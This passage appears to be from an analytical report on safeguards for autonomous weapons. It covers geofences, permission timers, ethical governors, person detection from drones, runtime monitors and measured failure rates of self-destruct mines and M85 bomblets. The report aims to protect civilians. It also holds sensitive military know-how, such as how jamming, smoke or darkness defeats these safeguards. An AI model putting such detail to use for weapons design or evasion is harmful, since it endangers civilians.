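The user can set the programmed boundary further inside the permitted area, but this quickly shrinks the area the weapon can search. If the permitted area is a square with sides of 10 km, a 1 km margin leaves 64 of its 100 km², and a 3 km margin leaves only 16. A munition that searches for 5 hours and 40 minutes at 75 m/s flies 1,530 km. With dead reckoning alone, and an error of 2% of the distance travelled, it would need a margin of about 31 km, which is wider than the whole square. Romania's 22 km seems ample for the naval drones, since 2% of 250 km is only 5 km, though unmeasured currents would add to that.

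A weapon can also correct its position without satellites by comparing the ground below with a stored map. It can use a radar or laser to measure the height of the terrain, or a camera to match images. A correction every 25 km would keep the 2% error to about 0.5 km, plus any error in the match itself. The method needs up-to-date maps and recognisable ground. Fog and smoke can hide the ground, snow can change how it looks, and shelling can alter a town so much that the software finds no match or, worse, a wrong one. The open sea has no features to match, so the method would not have helped the drones in the Black Sea until they were near land.

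The simplest remedy is to disarm the weapon when its estimated error exceeds the margin. With the figures above, it could still complete any attack that needed less than 50 km of flight under jamming. Beyond that distance, a jammer would defeat every such munition, and commanders object to weapons that disarm when they lose their link for the same reason. On its own, this rule also does not work against spoofing, because the estimated error stays small.

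Image matching and automatic disarming work best together over land. A match can show that the satellite position is false, and the disarming rule applies where the camera cannot see the ground. The army would then lose some lawful attacks in bad weather, which seems acceptable where people live just outside the boundary.

### Armed or disarmed by default

Designers must also decide what a weapon does when it receives no new instructions. It can stay armed until it receives an abort command or reaches a limit, or it can disarm after a set period unless someone renews its permission to attack before then. The permission signals described earlier, sent every second, are a very strict form of renewal.

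A weapon that stays armed until an operator stops it will keep attacking if its receiver breaks, its link is jammed or the operator falls asleep, so these faults lead to missed stops. If the weapon instead needs an operator to keep renewing its permission to attack, the same faults will disarm it, which leads to false stops.

The length of each permission affects how soon the munition disarms after the link is jammed and how easily an enemy can disarm it on purpose. Suppose the munition in the convoy example needs a new permission every 30 minutes. The enemy jams the link at 10.30, so the last permission runs out by 11.00, just as the convoy drives in. If each permission lasted an hour, the last one could run until 11.30, and the munition could hit the leading truck at 11.04. Half-hour permissions are also harder to exploit than signals sent every second, because the enemy would have to block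 the link for up to half an hour, rather than a few seconds, to disarm the munition.

Renewal protects civilians only if someone looks at the area first. If an operator renews every half hour out of habit, the weapon once again stays armed unless someone stops it. An army could require a new surveillance image before each renewal, but it would then need a drone or an observer to supply the image.

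It makes sense for a ship's gun to stay armed during a missile attack unless the crew stops it, because they can switch it off on the spot and a false stop could kill them. A munition that spends hours out of sight should switch itself off unless the user renews its permission to attack. If it stops by mistake, the user usually loses one munition and one opportunity, but if it fails to stop when it should, it may kill a busload of people.

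If a weapon has no receiver, its timer cannot be renewed, so the user gives permission once and must be able to justify it for the timer's full length. Boulanin and colleagues argue that the longer a weapon operates, the narrower its target profile and area need to be.

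## Can the weapon itself recognise that the area is no longer clear?

In the convoy example, a timer stops the munition on schedule and a geofence stops it at the edge of the district, but neither responds when twelve trucks and buses drive in. The munition's camera is pointed at the district, so if its software could detect that the area had changed, the munition could break off the attack without a radio link or anybody watching.

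Engineers have proposed three designs. In the first, the software looks for protected people and symbols and does not attack if it finds them. In the second, it does not attack if it detects anything unlike the data it was trained on. In the third, a separate, simpler program checks the conditions under which the weapon is safe to use and takes over if one of them is no longer met.

### Refusing to attack protected people

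Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose the least demanding form of refusal. People choose the target as usual, and the weapon carries a program that recognises a short, fixed list of things it must not hit, such as a red cross, a protected site or someone surrendering. If one of these unexpectedly appears in the target area, the weapon overrides the order and switches to a fail-safe. Galliott and Scholz call this a "minimally-just" weapon because the program can prevent an attack but never start one.

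They report no test of the idea. They argue that even a simple filter would prevent some of the mistakes that weapons make now, such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses. But a passenger train carries no protected symbol, so the list would need an extra entry to spare it. The trucks in the convoy example carry no symbol either, and the weapon attacks whatever is not on its list.

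Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a more ambitious filter, the ethical governor, which his team described in 2009. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that release the weapon. An attack has to pass four tests:

1. The weapon has identified the target with at least the certainty set for the mission.
2. No prohibition applies. The laws of war supply some prohibitions, such as the one on damaging hospitals, and the orders for the mission supply others.
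3. An order obliges the weapon to attack this kind of target. If the attack is merely allowed, the weapon holds its fire.
4. The expected harm to civilians is acceptable given the target's military value. The software searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination that does the least harm.

Arkin's team tried the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural site. In the other, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

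These scenarios tested the governor's reasoning but not its ability to identify what was in the area, because the simulator supplied the cemetery, the hospital and a correct label for the enemy. Arkin's team acknowledged that the design assumes accurate target identification, which they believed would become possible. If the software misidentifies a refugee's truck as a troop carrier with high confidence, the truck can pass all four tests.

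Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, objects that the governor has a finite list of constraints and cannot learn, while war produces more situations than anyone can program for. He expects the governor to block many lawful attacks. A list with gaps can also allow an unlawful attack that no constraint covers. Musandu proposes a switch that turns each sighting of a target into a time-stamped record and compares it with a set of rules. If the record triggers two rules, the switch cancels both actions and waits for the next sighting. This is a simple way to make a weapon hold its fire when its own data conflict, but it doesn't help when the data are consistent but wrong.

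In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) raise an objection that would apply even to a governor that never made a mistake. The law permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not require them, so a human can still hold fire. They argue that autonomous weapons lack this freedom and systematically use as much force as the law authorises. Arkin's third test reduces the problem, since the weapon attacks only when an order obliges it to. But a soldier who senses that something is wrong with a supposedly empty street can wait without being able to say which rule applies, and nobody can write that hunch into a list of prohibitions.

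### Symbols the sensors cannot read

Many weapons could not detect a painted red cross even if they were programmed to look for one. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) points out that a painted emblem shows up only in visible light, while many weapons search with radar or heat sensors. One such weapon is the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that looks for vehicles within about 150 m and attacks without confirmation from a person. It checks an object's shape, material and temperature, and two of the three must match those of a target. Several armies use the same armoured vehicle for troops and for the wounded, and painting a cross on it changes none of these properties.

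Hinck and colleagues suggest that hospitals broadcast a coded radio signal. The weapon would check the code and position against a database, exchange a second signal with a tag on the building, and then turn away. The exchange could begin up to 30 seconds before impact. The system would not work if the weapon could not reach the database, and it suits only buildings in fixed locations.

For people on the move, they consider the reverse arrangement, in which every portable weapon in the world carries a radio tag and anyone without a tag counts as protected. This would cover refugees, who carry no emblem. But it would also require every army to make its own soldiers easier for the enemy to find, and they acknowledge that it depends on all nations being willing to take part.

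They also propose training software to recognise from posture that someone is wounded or surrendering. The small computers in missiles and drones limit how large such a program can be.

Even recognition of existing emblems seems to have had little attention. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published in April 2026, reports that the US Defense Department does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers, and that protected emblems appear to be missing from the training data or treated as background noise. It calls for a pass/fail test in which the software must not recommend a strike when an emblem is present. Such a test would be easy to specify, but aid organisations also use many logos of their own and often travel in armoured convoys, which makes them look military.

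### Finding people from the air

To spare people without emblems, a weapon must first detect them. Most of the public evidence on this comes from civilian search and rescue. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, finds that most aerial datasets labelled only for people were made for search and rescue. These datasets are a reasonable substitute for weapons data because a search drone and a munition both have to find small figures in a large landscape, but none of the error rates below was measured on a weapon.

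*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) digitally added smoke, dust, darkness and other conditions to two such datasets, HERIDAL, photographed from high altitude, and SARD, photographed from lower down. It tested three detectors, with the confidence threshold fixed beforehand on clear images, as it would be on a real flight. The table gives the share of people found at the most severe setting, from the worst detector to the best.

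| Condition | High altitude | Lower altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

The low-light setting corresponds to a dim dusk, not full night. One detector was also tested on 300 real night-time drone images and found 2 of the 759 people in them. Darkness may not be the only reason it missed so many, because it was trained on rural scenes and the night images showed cities. Further training on artificially darkened images improved detection in other artificially darkened images, but only raised the number of people found in the real night images from 2 to 4.

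Thermal cameras do not need light. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) trained a standard detector on thermal images and tested it on recordings not used in training. It gave roughly one false alarm in every seven images and found only about 55% of the people, though that is far better than 2 in 759.

They also flew a drone over a trail and counted how often one of the detector's 16 most likely locations contained the person. The best version succeeded in 92% of samples when the person was walking in red on bright gravel 117 m below, but in at most 7.5% when the person kept still in ordinary earth-coloured clothes and the drone was at 60 m or higher. The clips show only one or two people at a single site, so the exact figures mean little. But the detector usually missed the kind of person most likely to be in a war zone, since the residents of Kherson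 hide under trees and the North Korean who crossed the border lay still all day.

Venkat and Anjali describe an earlier drone that found 38 of 42 people hidden under forest canopy by combining many thermal images. The people had to stay still, and the drone flew at about 35 m and 1 m/s, while the munition in the convoy example flies 75 times faster.

Scores on test images can also mislead. In a real search for a missing hiker, again described by Venkat and Anjali, researchers ran a detector on 18,759 video frames. It had found 84% of people on a standard test, but in the search it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team and labelled bushes and rocks as people.

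### Abstaining from the unfamiliar

Software can also flag unfamiliar inputs, so its designers do not have to list everything that deserves protection. This method, called out-of-distribution detection, scores each input by how much it differs from the training data and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. A weapon using this method would hold its fire when it flagged something.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes two possible errors. The program can flag a familiar input, which on a weapon means a false stop, or accept an unfamiliar one, which may mean a missed stop. A common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. Another measure, FPR95, is easier to relate to a weapon. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as the share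 of unfamiliar objects the program accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. At that threshold, a weapon with an FPR95 of 40% would let through 40% of unfamiliar objects and wrongly stop for 5% of familiar ones.

The field is improving. The training method VOS lowered FPR95 by about 13 percentage points compared with an earlier method, on both everyday photographs and pictures taken from cars. These are again civilian images and, unlike the previous ones, they are not aerial.

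The usual test is also easier than battlefield conditions. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) explains that the standard procedure scores an object only if the detector has already drawn a box around it with enough confidence. An unfamiliar object that the detector overlooks therefore counts as neither a success nor a failure. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) corrects this with a benchmark that also counts overlooked objects and those that the detector mistakes for a known class. For a weapon, the objects it overlooks matter at least as much as those it detects, since a family beside the target is in danger whether or not the software draws a box around them.

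The standard procedure also gives a rough idea of the number of false alarms. On the driving pictures, it scores 206,339 familiar detections and, in the larger of two test sets, 2,382 unfamiliar ones. A threshold that flags 5% of the familiar detections produces about 10,300 false alarms, more than four for every unfamiliar detection in that set.

The closest thing to military evidence comes from US Navy and Air Force laboratories. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, used public sets of simulated and measured radar images to compare how unfamiliar the data were with how often the software classified them correctly. They found that unfamiliarity cannot be used as a proxy for classification accuracy. A weapon may therefore misclassify inputs that it has not flagged as unfamiliar and correctly classify some that it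 has.

This is a serious problem for an exclusion zone, because civilians often don't look unusual to the software. A refugee's truck that resembles a troop carrier is dangerous because it looks like the training data. Just Security raises a similar possibility about two attacks on cars, one by a US drone in Kabul in 2021 and one by an Israeli missile in southern Lebanon in 2023. In both cases people had just loaded jugs of water, and software trained to spot car bombs might have matched this to the pattern it had learned. Nobody outside the armed forces knows whether software was involved. If it was, a program that looks for the unfamiliar would probably not have raised an alarm, since the scene resembled what the software had learned to find.

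Out-of-distribution detection is more useful when the surroundings change. Snow, smoke or a damaged lens can make the whole picture unlike the training data. If the weapon then holds fire, it avoids relying on a detector that may no longer work.

### A separate monitor

Aircraft and self-driving cars use a third approach, runtime assurance. A complex program does the normal work. A much simpler program, the monitor, checks whether stated conditions still hold, and a backup routine takes over if they do not. Engineers then have to show that the monitor detects a failed condition in time and that the backup works, instead of proving that the complex program is always right.

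The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind to prevent crashes into the ground. It compares the predicted flight path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to lose the last chance to pull up, the system rolls the aircraft upright and makes it climb. It waits until that moment so it doesn't interrupt pilots flying low on purpose. In a self-driving car, the conditions may include the type of road, the weather and the speed, and the backup may be to slow down and stop at the roadside.

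The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. The munition described earlier, flying at 75 m/s, must start to turn at least 175 m from its target. If the monitor checks once a second, the munition covers 75 m between checks, so the monitor may have to break off the attack as far out as 250 m.

Light is a good condition to monitor. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend measuring it during the flight, because the sensor is cheap and their detectors fail completely in the dark. Haze is harder to monitor. In their tests, the heaviest smoke and the heaviest dust reduced the picture's contrast by almost the same amount, yet one detector found 39% of people through the smoke and 6% through the dust. A monitor that measured only contrast would rate the two conditions as about equally bad.

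The F-16 can compute its distance from the ground, but no instrument measures whether an area contains civilians, so designers have to choose something measurable that tends to change when civilians arrive. For the district in the convoy example, they could set a limit of three moving vehicles, because the surveillance flight had found the streets empty. Twelve trucks and buses would exceed the limit, and the munition would hold its fire without having to recognise anybody as a civilian. An enemy column of twelve vehicles would also exceed it, so the army would lose some of its best targets. The count would also miss civilians who are not in moving vehicles, such as a family hiding in a cellar.

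### Sixty looks

Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor checks the district 60 times during a mission, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm when the area is clear. If the checks are independent, the chance of no false alarms in all 60 is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. The monitor would therefore stop about 45% of valid missions.

The designers can raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor will then miss more civilians. The table assumes that the monitor's scores for a clear area follow a bell curve and that the presence of civilians shifts the curve up by three standard deviations.

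| False alarms per look | Valid missions stopped in 60 looks | Chance of missing civilians in one look |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 9% |
| 1% | 45% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 54% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 76% |

An army that wants to complete 94% of its valid missions would have to accept a monitor that misses civilians more than half the time it looks at them. A better sensor would improve the results throughout the table, but the designers would still have to choose between completing more valid missions and missing fewer civilians.

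The monitor has 60 chances to raise a false alarm but at most one to detect the convoy. The munition searches from 8.20 to 14.00, so 60 evenly spaced looks come 5 minutes 40 seconds apart. The convoy is in the district for only 4 minutes 20 seconds before the munition hits the leading truck. There is about a 24% chance that no look falls in that time. With the 1% threshold, the total chance of a missed stop is about 43%. Looking ten times as often would ensure that some looks fall while the convoy is there, but if the threshold stayed the same and the looks were independent, false alarms would stop almost every valid mission.

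A monitor set up in one place may perform worse in another. When Venkat and Anjali set their standard detector's threshold at one location, it produced 1.7 to 3.4 times the intended number of false alarms at new ones. If the 1% monitor's false alarms rose by the same factor, it would stop 64% to 87% of valid missions instead of 45%.

### Why more looks may not help

These calculations wrongly assume that each look is independent. Each look covers the same ground, in much the same light, with the same camera and software. Venkat and Anjali note that a single background object can cause false alarms in successive frames. If a warm rock sets off the monitor once, it will probably do so again on the next pass.

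This reduces the number of false stops. In the extreme case, where all false alarms come from such lasting features, one mission in 100 would have an alarm at every look and the other 99 would have none. The monitor would then stop 1% of valid missions instead of 45%, and a real monitor would fall somewhere in between. But the remaining false alarms would be harder to filter out. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut independent false alarms from one in 100 to one in 10,000, but the warm rock would trigger both alarms.

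Designers who treat repeated looks as independent can underestimate the risk of missing civilians. If a monitor misses people in 25% of looks and the looks are independent, it misses them five times in a row only 0.1% of the time, which makes five looks about 250 times less likely to miss people than one. But if the monitor misses them because of dust, the dust is still there for the later looks, and five looks may be hardly better than one. Looks from a different angle, or with a different type of sensor, add more protection than further looks with the same camera.

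### An empty picture

When a detector misses people, the operator or the software receives the same empty picture as it would from a deserted street. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that their detectors mostly missed people altogether instead of marking them in the wrong place, so the output gave no sign of the failure.

The more often a detector finds people who are there, the more strongly an empty picture suggests that the area is clear. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone is in view, and the detector never raises a false alarm. In clear daylight it finds a person 80% of the time, so an empty picture lowers that chance from 10% to about 2%. At night, if it finds 2 people in 759, an empty picture leaves the chance within 0.1 percentage points of 10%. A hundred such pictures might provide no more evidence than one, for the reasons just given.

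A weapon that attacks unless it detects a civilian is most dangerous when its view is poor, because that is when it is most likely to miss people. The alternative is to let it attack only while the monitor confirms that it could detect people if they were there. This requires enough light, a clear view, a suitable height and a detector tested in similar terrain. Under this rule, a weapon with an ordinary camera could not attack at night, and an enemy could prevent an attack with a smoke grenade. Even in perfect daylight, the monitor could confirm only that the camera can see the street, and residents may be indoors.

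## How well have self-destruct and self-neutralising mechanisms worked in the field?

Built-in mechanisms that destroy or disable a munition need no camera, map or radio link, and they have a much longer record than on-board sensing or geofences. Armed forces have fitted them to mines and cluster munitions for decades, and clearance teams have counted some of the munitions left behind when the mechanisms failed.

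### Three rules from 1907

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 already required some weapons to disable themselves. Under Article 1, as reproduced by the U.S. State Department, an unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it, a moored mine as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed.

A clock is enough to meet the first rule, a switch on the mooring is enough for the second, and a valve that floods the torpedo at the end of its run is enough for the third. The article sets no time limit for a mine that stays attached to its mooring cable.

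*1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history of the treaty, finds that the treaty has never strictly applied in any war. It binds the parties to a war only if all of them have joined it, and it covers only contact mines, not modern ones that react to a ship's magnetism or sound, though it has influenced customary law. There is little evidence of how well self-disarming switches work, because a loose mine that disarms itself does no damage and attracts little attention. One that stays armed may hit a ship, as a drifting mine did in the Black Sea in 2022.

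### A fence or a timer

On land, the main rules on such mechanisms are in Amended Protocol II to the CCW, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996). An army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand can keep them in a marked area, with a fence or something similar to keep civilians out and soldiers to monitor it, and clear them before it leaves. Otherwise, it must use mines that destroy themselves, with self-deactivation as a backup. Anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance must always have both mechanisms.

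A technical annex allows at most 10% of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 to still work as a mine after 120 days.

If an army lays 10,000 mines that only just meet this standard, 1,000 are left after 30 days and ten still work after 120. The backup can therefore fail in only 1% of the mines that need it (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001). Neither mechanism has to be extraordinarily reliable, but the 1% must hold for mines whose self-destruct mechanism has already failed. If the fault that stopped the timer also keeps the battery from running down in 5% of those 1,000 mines, 50 still work instead of ten.

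The protocol has several gaps. An army can use mines without timers if it fences and monitors the minefield, but it no longer has to do either if the enemy forces it out of the area. Whoever captures the ground must maintain the protection only as far as feasible. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible", with no failure-rate limits. Hand-laid anti-vehicle mines need no such mechanism or backup. Where failure-rate limits do apply, they are requirements for design and manufacture, so nobody has to count the failures after a war.

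Most countries have accepted a stricter rule, the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines whether or not they self-destruct. The treaty binds 162 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

### The Gulf War, 1991

US forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines during the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Most American systems of this type can be set so that their mines self-destruct after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If a mine fails to self-destruct, its battery should run down within 120 days. The Pentagon put the reliability of the self-destruct mechanism at 99.99% and that of the battery mechanism at more than 99.999%. If the two fail independently, both should fail in no more than one mine in a billion.

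With a self-destruct failure rate of 0.01%, 118,000 mines should leave about 12 duds (munitions that failed to explode). Kuwait hired an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems, to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield. The company reported 1,977 dud American mines in that sector alone.

In its reply to GAO's draft, the US Department of Defense called the CMS figures questionable. CMS had listed 746 duds of the RAAM, an artillery-fired anti-tank mine, although US forces had fired only 432 RAAMs during the war. The department concluded that CMS had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of mine systems. GAO answered that the department had offered no figures of its own.

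The objection is a good reason to distrust the RAAM figure. Without the RAAMs, 1,231 duds remain, which is about 1% of all the mines that US forces reported using and 100 times the claimed rate. Some Pentagon experts suggested that US forces might have used many thousands more mines than they recorded. But at a dud rate of 0.01%, US forces would have needed about 12 million mines to leave 1,231 duds, and they took only 2.2 million to the region. The claimed rate could then be right only if CMS had misidentified almost everything it found. That is hard to believe, because the Pentagon's own manager for mine programmes visited the clearance operation and judged its methods, training and records thorough and accurate.

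The CMS count is less useful for establishing the true failure rate. Small Arms Review reports that 27,967 of the mines used, just under a quarter, were anti-personnel mines, yet these make up more than half of the duds on the CMS list. Anti-personnel mines may have failed more often, or clearance workers may have confused the two kinds. The US Army's field manual states that 2–5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended, which is more plausible than the Pentagon's claim. That would mean between 2,400 and 5,900 duds across the whole battlefield.

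The Pentagon based its claim on proving-ground tests of nearly 67,000 mines, none of which remained live afterwards. That result means the true failure rate under the same conditions is very probably below one in 22,000. But the count of live mines left out those that never armed, which still contain explosive and have to be cleared. Other military tests counted such duds. An Army study from 2000 found dud rates of more than 7% for RAAMs with short timers and more than 10% for those with long ones. In a test of another scatterable mine system, the Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed. These included 24 that had not armed, one dud that could still explode, six that exploded early and one that exploded late.

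Little can be learned about the backup from the Kuwait count, because clearance went on long after the batteries should have run down and mines were counted as duds whether or not their batteries were dead. CMS staff reported what they took to be mines from Gator, an air-dropped system, exploding with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, and they suspected the desert heat. If they were right, a mine can explode even after its battery has run down as intended.

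### The M85 in Lebanon, 2006

The most closely studied evidence on self-destruct mechanisms comes from the M85, a bomblet made by Israel Military Industries (IMI). Bomblets, also called submunitions, are small explosives that a cluster munition releases in large numbers in the air. The M85 does not select targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon. It is designed to explode when it lands, but it also lights a slow-burning delay as it arms itself in the air. If the bomblet does not explode on impact, the delay should set off the detonator 15 seconds after it was lit, usually five to seven seconds after landing.

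When British forces fired M85 bomblets in Iraq in 2003, their commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. Norway tested 9,408 M85s in 2006 and found 104 duds, or 1.11%.

In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) measured the dud rate of bomblets that Israel had fired into southern Lebanon during its 2006 war with Hezbollah. Each shell carries 49 bomblets and leaves behind an empty casing and part of its base. The researchers counted these remains to work out how many bomblets had fallen on a site. A clearance team then searched for duds on the surface and underground, and the researchers added duds that others had already removed from known positions. They could calculate a firm rate at three sites.

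| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | At most 4 | At most 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

These figures leave out shells that failed to open or opened too close to the ground. At Bafliyah, three such shells left another 43 duds, and counting them would raise the dud rate for the whole site to 25%. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of the bomblet's fuze, but people who live nearby have to cope with all 49 duds.

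Eight shells are a small sample, and the researchers knew of the sites only because somebody had found duds there. At the Norwegian rate of 1.11%, about 58% of shells would leave no duds, and nobody would have reported where those shells fell. Missing them probably makes the measured rate too high, but it cannot explain a tenfold difference. If bomblets fail independently at the Norwegian rate, only about one shell in 58,000 would leave six or more duds, as the one at Bafliyah did.

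IMI claims a failure rate of less than 1% for the M85 bomblet, according to Ynetnews. Some countries that bought it, notably Switzerland, say they have modified their versions. King and colleagues reply that minor changes would not affect most causes of failure. One of the three researchers worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance organisation that campaigns against cluster munitions, but another was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Norway had M85s in its stockpile.

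### What the Norwegian tests measured

The Norwegian tests provided less evidence about the self-destruct mechanism than the number of bomblets suggests. Almost all of the bomblets exploded without it because they landed on flat, hard gravel. Another 95 never armed, and the self-destruct mechanism cannot work in an unarmed M85. That left 35 bomblets in which the mechanism could have made a difference, and it worked in 26 of them (74%).

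If the M85 had had no self-destruct mechanism, Norway would have found 130 duds in its test instead of 104, a rate of 1.38% instead of 1.11%. The low dud rate was therefore due much more to the impact fuze and the hard ground than to the self-destruct mechanism, which was supposed to make the M85 acceptable.

In Lebanon, about half of the duds from normally opened shells were fully armed, so both the impact fuze and the self-destruct mechanism had failed. These were roughly 5% of the bomblets in the table. If the self-destruct mechanism worked 74% of the time there too, the impact fuze must have failed in about a fifth of all the bomblets, which would be surprising on mostly hard, stony ground. A simpler explanation is that the two often fail together, because they share one detonator and neither can set off the bomblet if it is faulty. King and colleagues also suspect faulty explosive parts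 in duds that had armed and showed no damage from before impact.

### Why munitions fail more often in war

Soft ground, snow and vegetation cushion the impact, so more bomblets fail to explode on landing and depend on the self-destruct mechanism. Each M85 also trails a ribbon that helps to arm it, and the ribbon can catch in a tree. Norway once planted spruces on its test range and found no bomblets caught in them, but clearance teams in Lebanon found many in olive trees.

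Scatterable mines have similar problems. Between 5% and 15% of them come to rest on their edges, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), and some types do not arm unless they settle within 30 seconds of landing. In Kuwait, the wind buried surface mines and uncovered buried ones.

Temperature and age affect the fuzes. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* mentions rockets whose bomblets had a 23% dud rate after testers cooled them to −25°F (about −32°C). The Army had not retested them at Gulf War temperatures. Slow-burning delays like the one in the M85 are especially sensitive to ageing. The head of the US Army's fuze office told a Red Cross meeting in 2007 that no test can adequately replace actual ageing.

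The launch can also damage a bomblet. M85s leave a spinning shell in stacks and can lever against one another, which may crimp the slot where an arming part has to slide. A stronger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster. In the Norwegian tests, the failure rate was 1.47% with the strongest charge tested, and longer guns, such as some of Israel's, can use an even stronger charge.

In Lebanon, however, the ground was mostly hard, the weather was good, and the gun crews were professionals firing from their own territory. The bomblets dated from 1990 and had been stored properly, so soft ground and old age explain little of the difference between 1% and 10%. Damage during release and faulty detonators are more likely causes, though King and colleagues could not determine how much each contributed. They expected worse results from old stocks fired into mud.

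More realistic tests would be expensive and dangerous, since someone has to find and examine every dud, which is much harder in deep snow or thick vegetation than on gravel. Even at the Norwegian range, the testers stopped for a day because the wind was too loud for the microphones that recorded the explosions.

### Duds that are supposed to be harmless

Some users and manufacturers count only "hazardous" duds, meaning those that have armed. By this measure, the M85's failure rate is sometimes given as 0.06%. To check whether unarmed duds were harmless, testers put some from the Norwegian trials into a concrete mixer to imitate rough handling and transport. Norwegian People's Aid reports that 19.4% of the M85s exploded.

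Few duds receive such rough treatment, so the 19.4% figure does not measure the risk to a child who picks one up. But the test shows that an unarmed dud can be dangerous. In April 2007, a buried M85 killed a woman who disturbed it while working in her garden in the Lebanese village of Aynata. The states that negotiated the 2008 ban on cluster munitions did not consider a self-destruct mechanism enough to exempt a bomblet.

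A mine with an electric fuze is much safer when its battery is dead than when its fuze has merely stuck, because without power it can no longer fire in the normal way. In one test of Gator mines, an anti-tank mine did not explode when triggered but activated when someone picked it up and shook it. A mine with a dead battery still contains explosive, however, and a farmer who finds a scattered mine cannot tell from the outside which kind of failure it has had.

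### Most of the benefit comes after the war

Self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms remove most of the long-term danger from mines, but the duds in Kuwait show that some remains. When the United States relaxed its limits on anti-personnel mines in 2020, the Department of Defense therefore went too far in arguing that these mechanisms would keep the mines from threatening civilians after a conflict.

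If 10,000 ordinary mines each work for 20 years, the total is 73 million mine-days, where a mine-day is one mine working for one day. If the mines instead only just meet the standard in Amended Protocol II, and all of them last the full 30 days, the total falls to about 460,000.

| Period | Mines still working, at most | Mine-days |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| Day 30 to day 120 | 1,000 | 90,000 |
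| Day 120 to 20 years | 10 | about 72,000 |

The mechanisms reduce mine-days by more than 99%, and the reduction would still be large if they failed several times as often. But about two thirds of the remaining mine-days, or 300,000, fall within the first 30 days, before any mechanism has failed. Even perfect timers would not prevent these, so a person who walks into the minefield in the first hour is in as much danger as if the mines had no timers.

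According to an Army account that GAO quotes, the Air Force flew more than 35 missions to drop Gator mines in the 1991 Gulf War without reporting or recording them, and American units later moved through minefields they had not known about. US records attribute none of the war's 81 American mine casualties to American mines, though they do not always identify the type of mine.

### Ukraine and Iran

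Evidence from more recent wars is not yet as good as that from Kuwait and Lebanon. The United States gave Ukraine anti-personnel mines in November and December 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025), but no clearance organisation appears to have published a count of how many failed to stop working on time. *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, from Norwegian People's Aid, gives a failure rate of at least 20% for American M42 and M46 bomblets. That figure comes from clearance work in other countries, and it doesn't measure how well self-destruct mechanisms work because those bomblets have none.

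In March 2026, photographs from a village near Shiraz in southern Iran appeared to show American Gator anti-tank mines. CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* reports that three weapons experts identified them for the research group Bellingcat, and that US Central Command declined to comment. Iranian state television said the devices had killed several people. One man reportedly died after picking up a mine that had landed near his car, according to Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons': Evidence Reveals US May Be Dropping Landmines on Iran* (2026). The annual Landmine Monitor concludes only that US forces "may have used" the mines in or near populated areas, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

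The photographs do not show how many of the mines failed, and some may not have failed. A mine of this type can lie in a street for days with its timer running normally before it explodes. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that one could explode beside someone who did not know it was there.

### When the self-destruct mechanism works

Suppose the officer in the convoy example had scattered mines over the district at 8.00, instead of launching a loitering munition, and had set them to self-destruct after four hours. American mines self-destruct after 80–100% of the set time, so these would start to explode at 11.12 and finish by noon. The convoy drives in at 11.00, when all the mines are still active. If the leading truck sets one off and the other vehicles stop, the passengers are standing in the minefield when the rest begin to self-destruct. If a single Gator dispenser's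 full load of 94 mines exploded at even intervals over those 48 minutes, there would be an explosion about every 30 seconds.

Self-neutralisation is clearly better for people who are in the area when the timer runs out, even though someone has to remove the explosives later. Self-destruction is better where the area is likely to be empty at that point and people will return afterwards, because it leaves fewer explosives for them to find.

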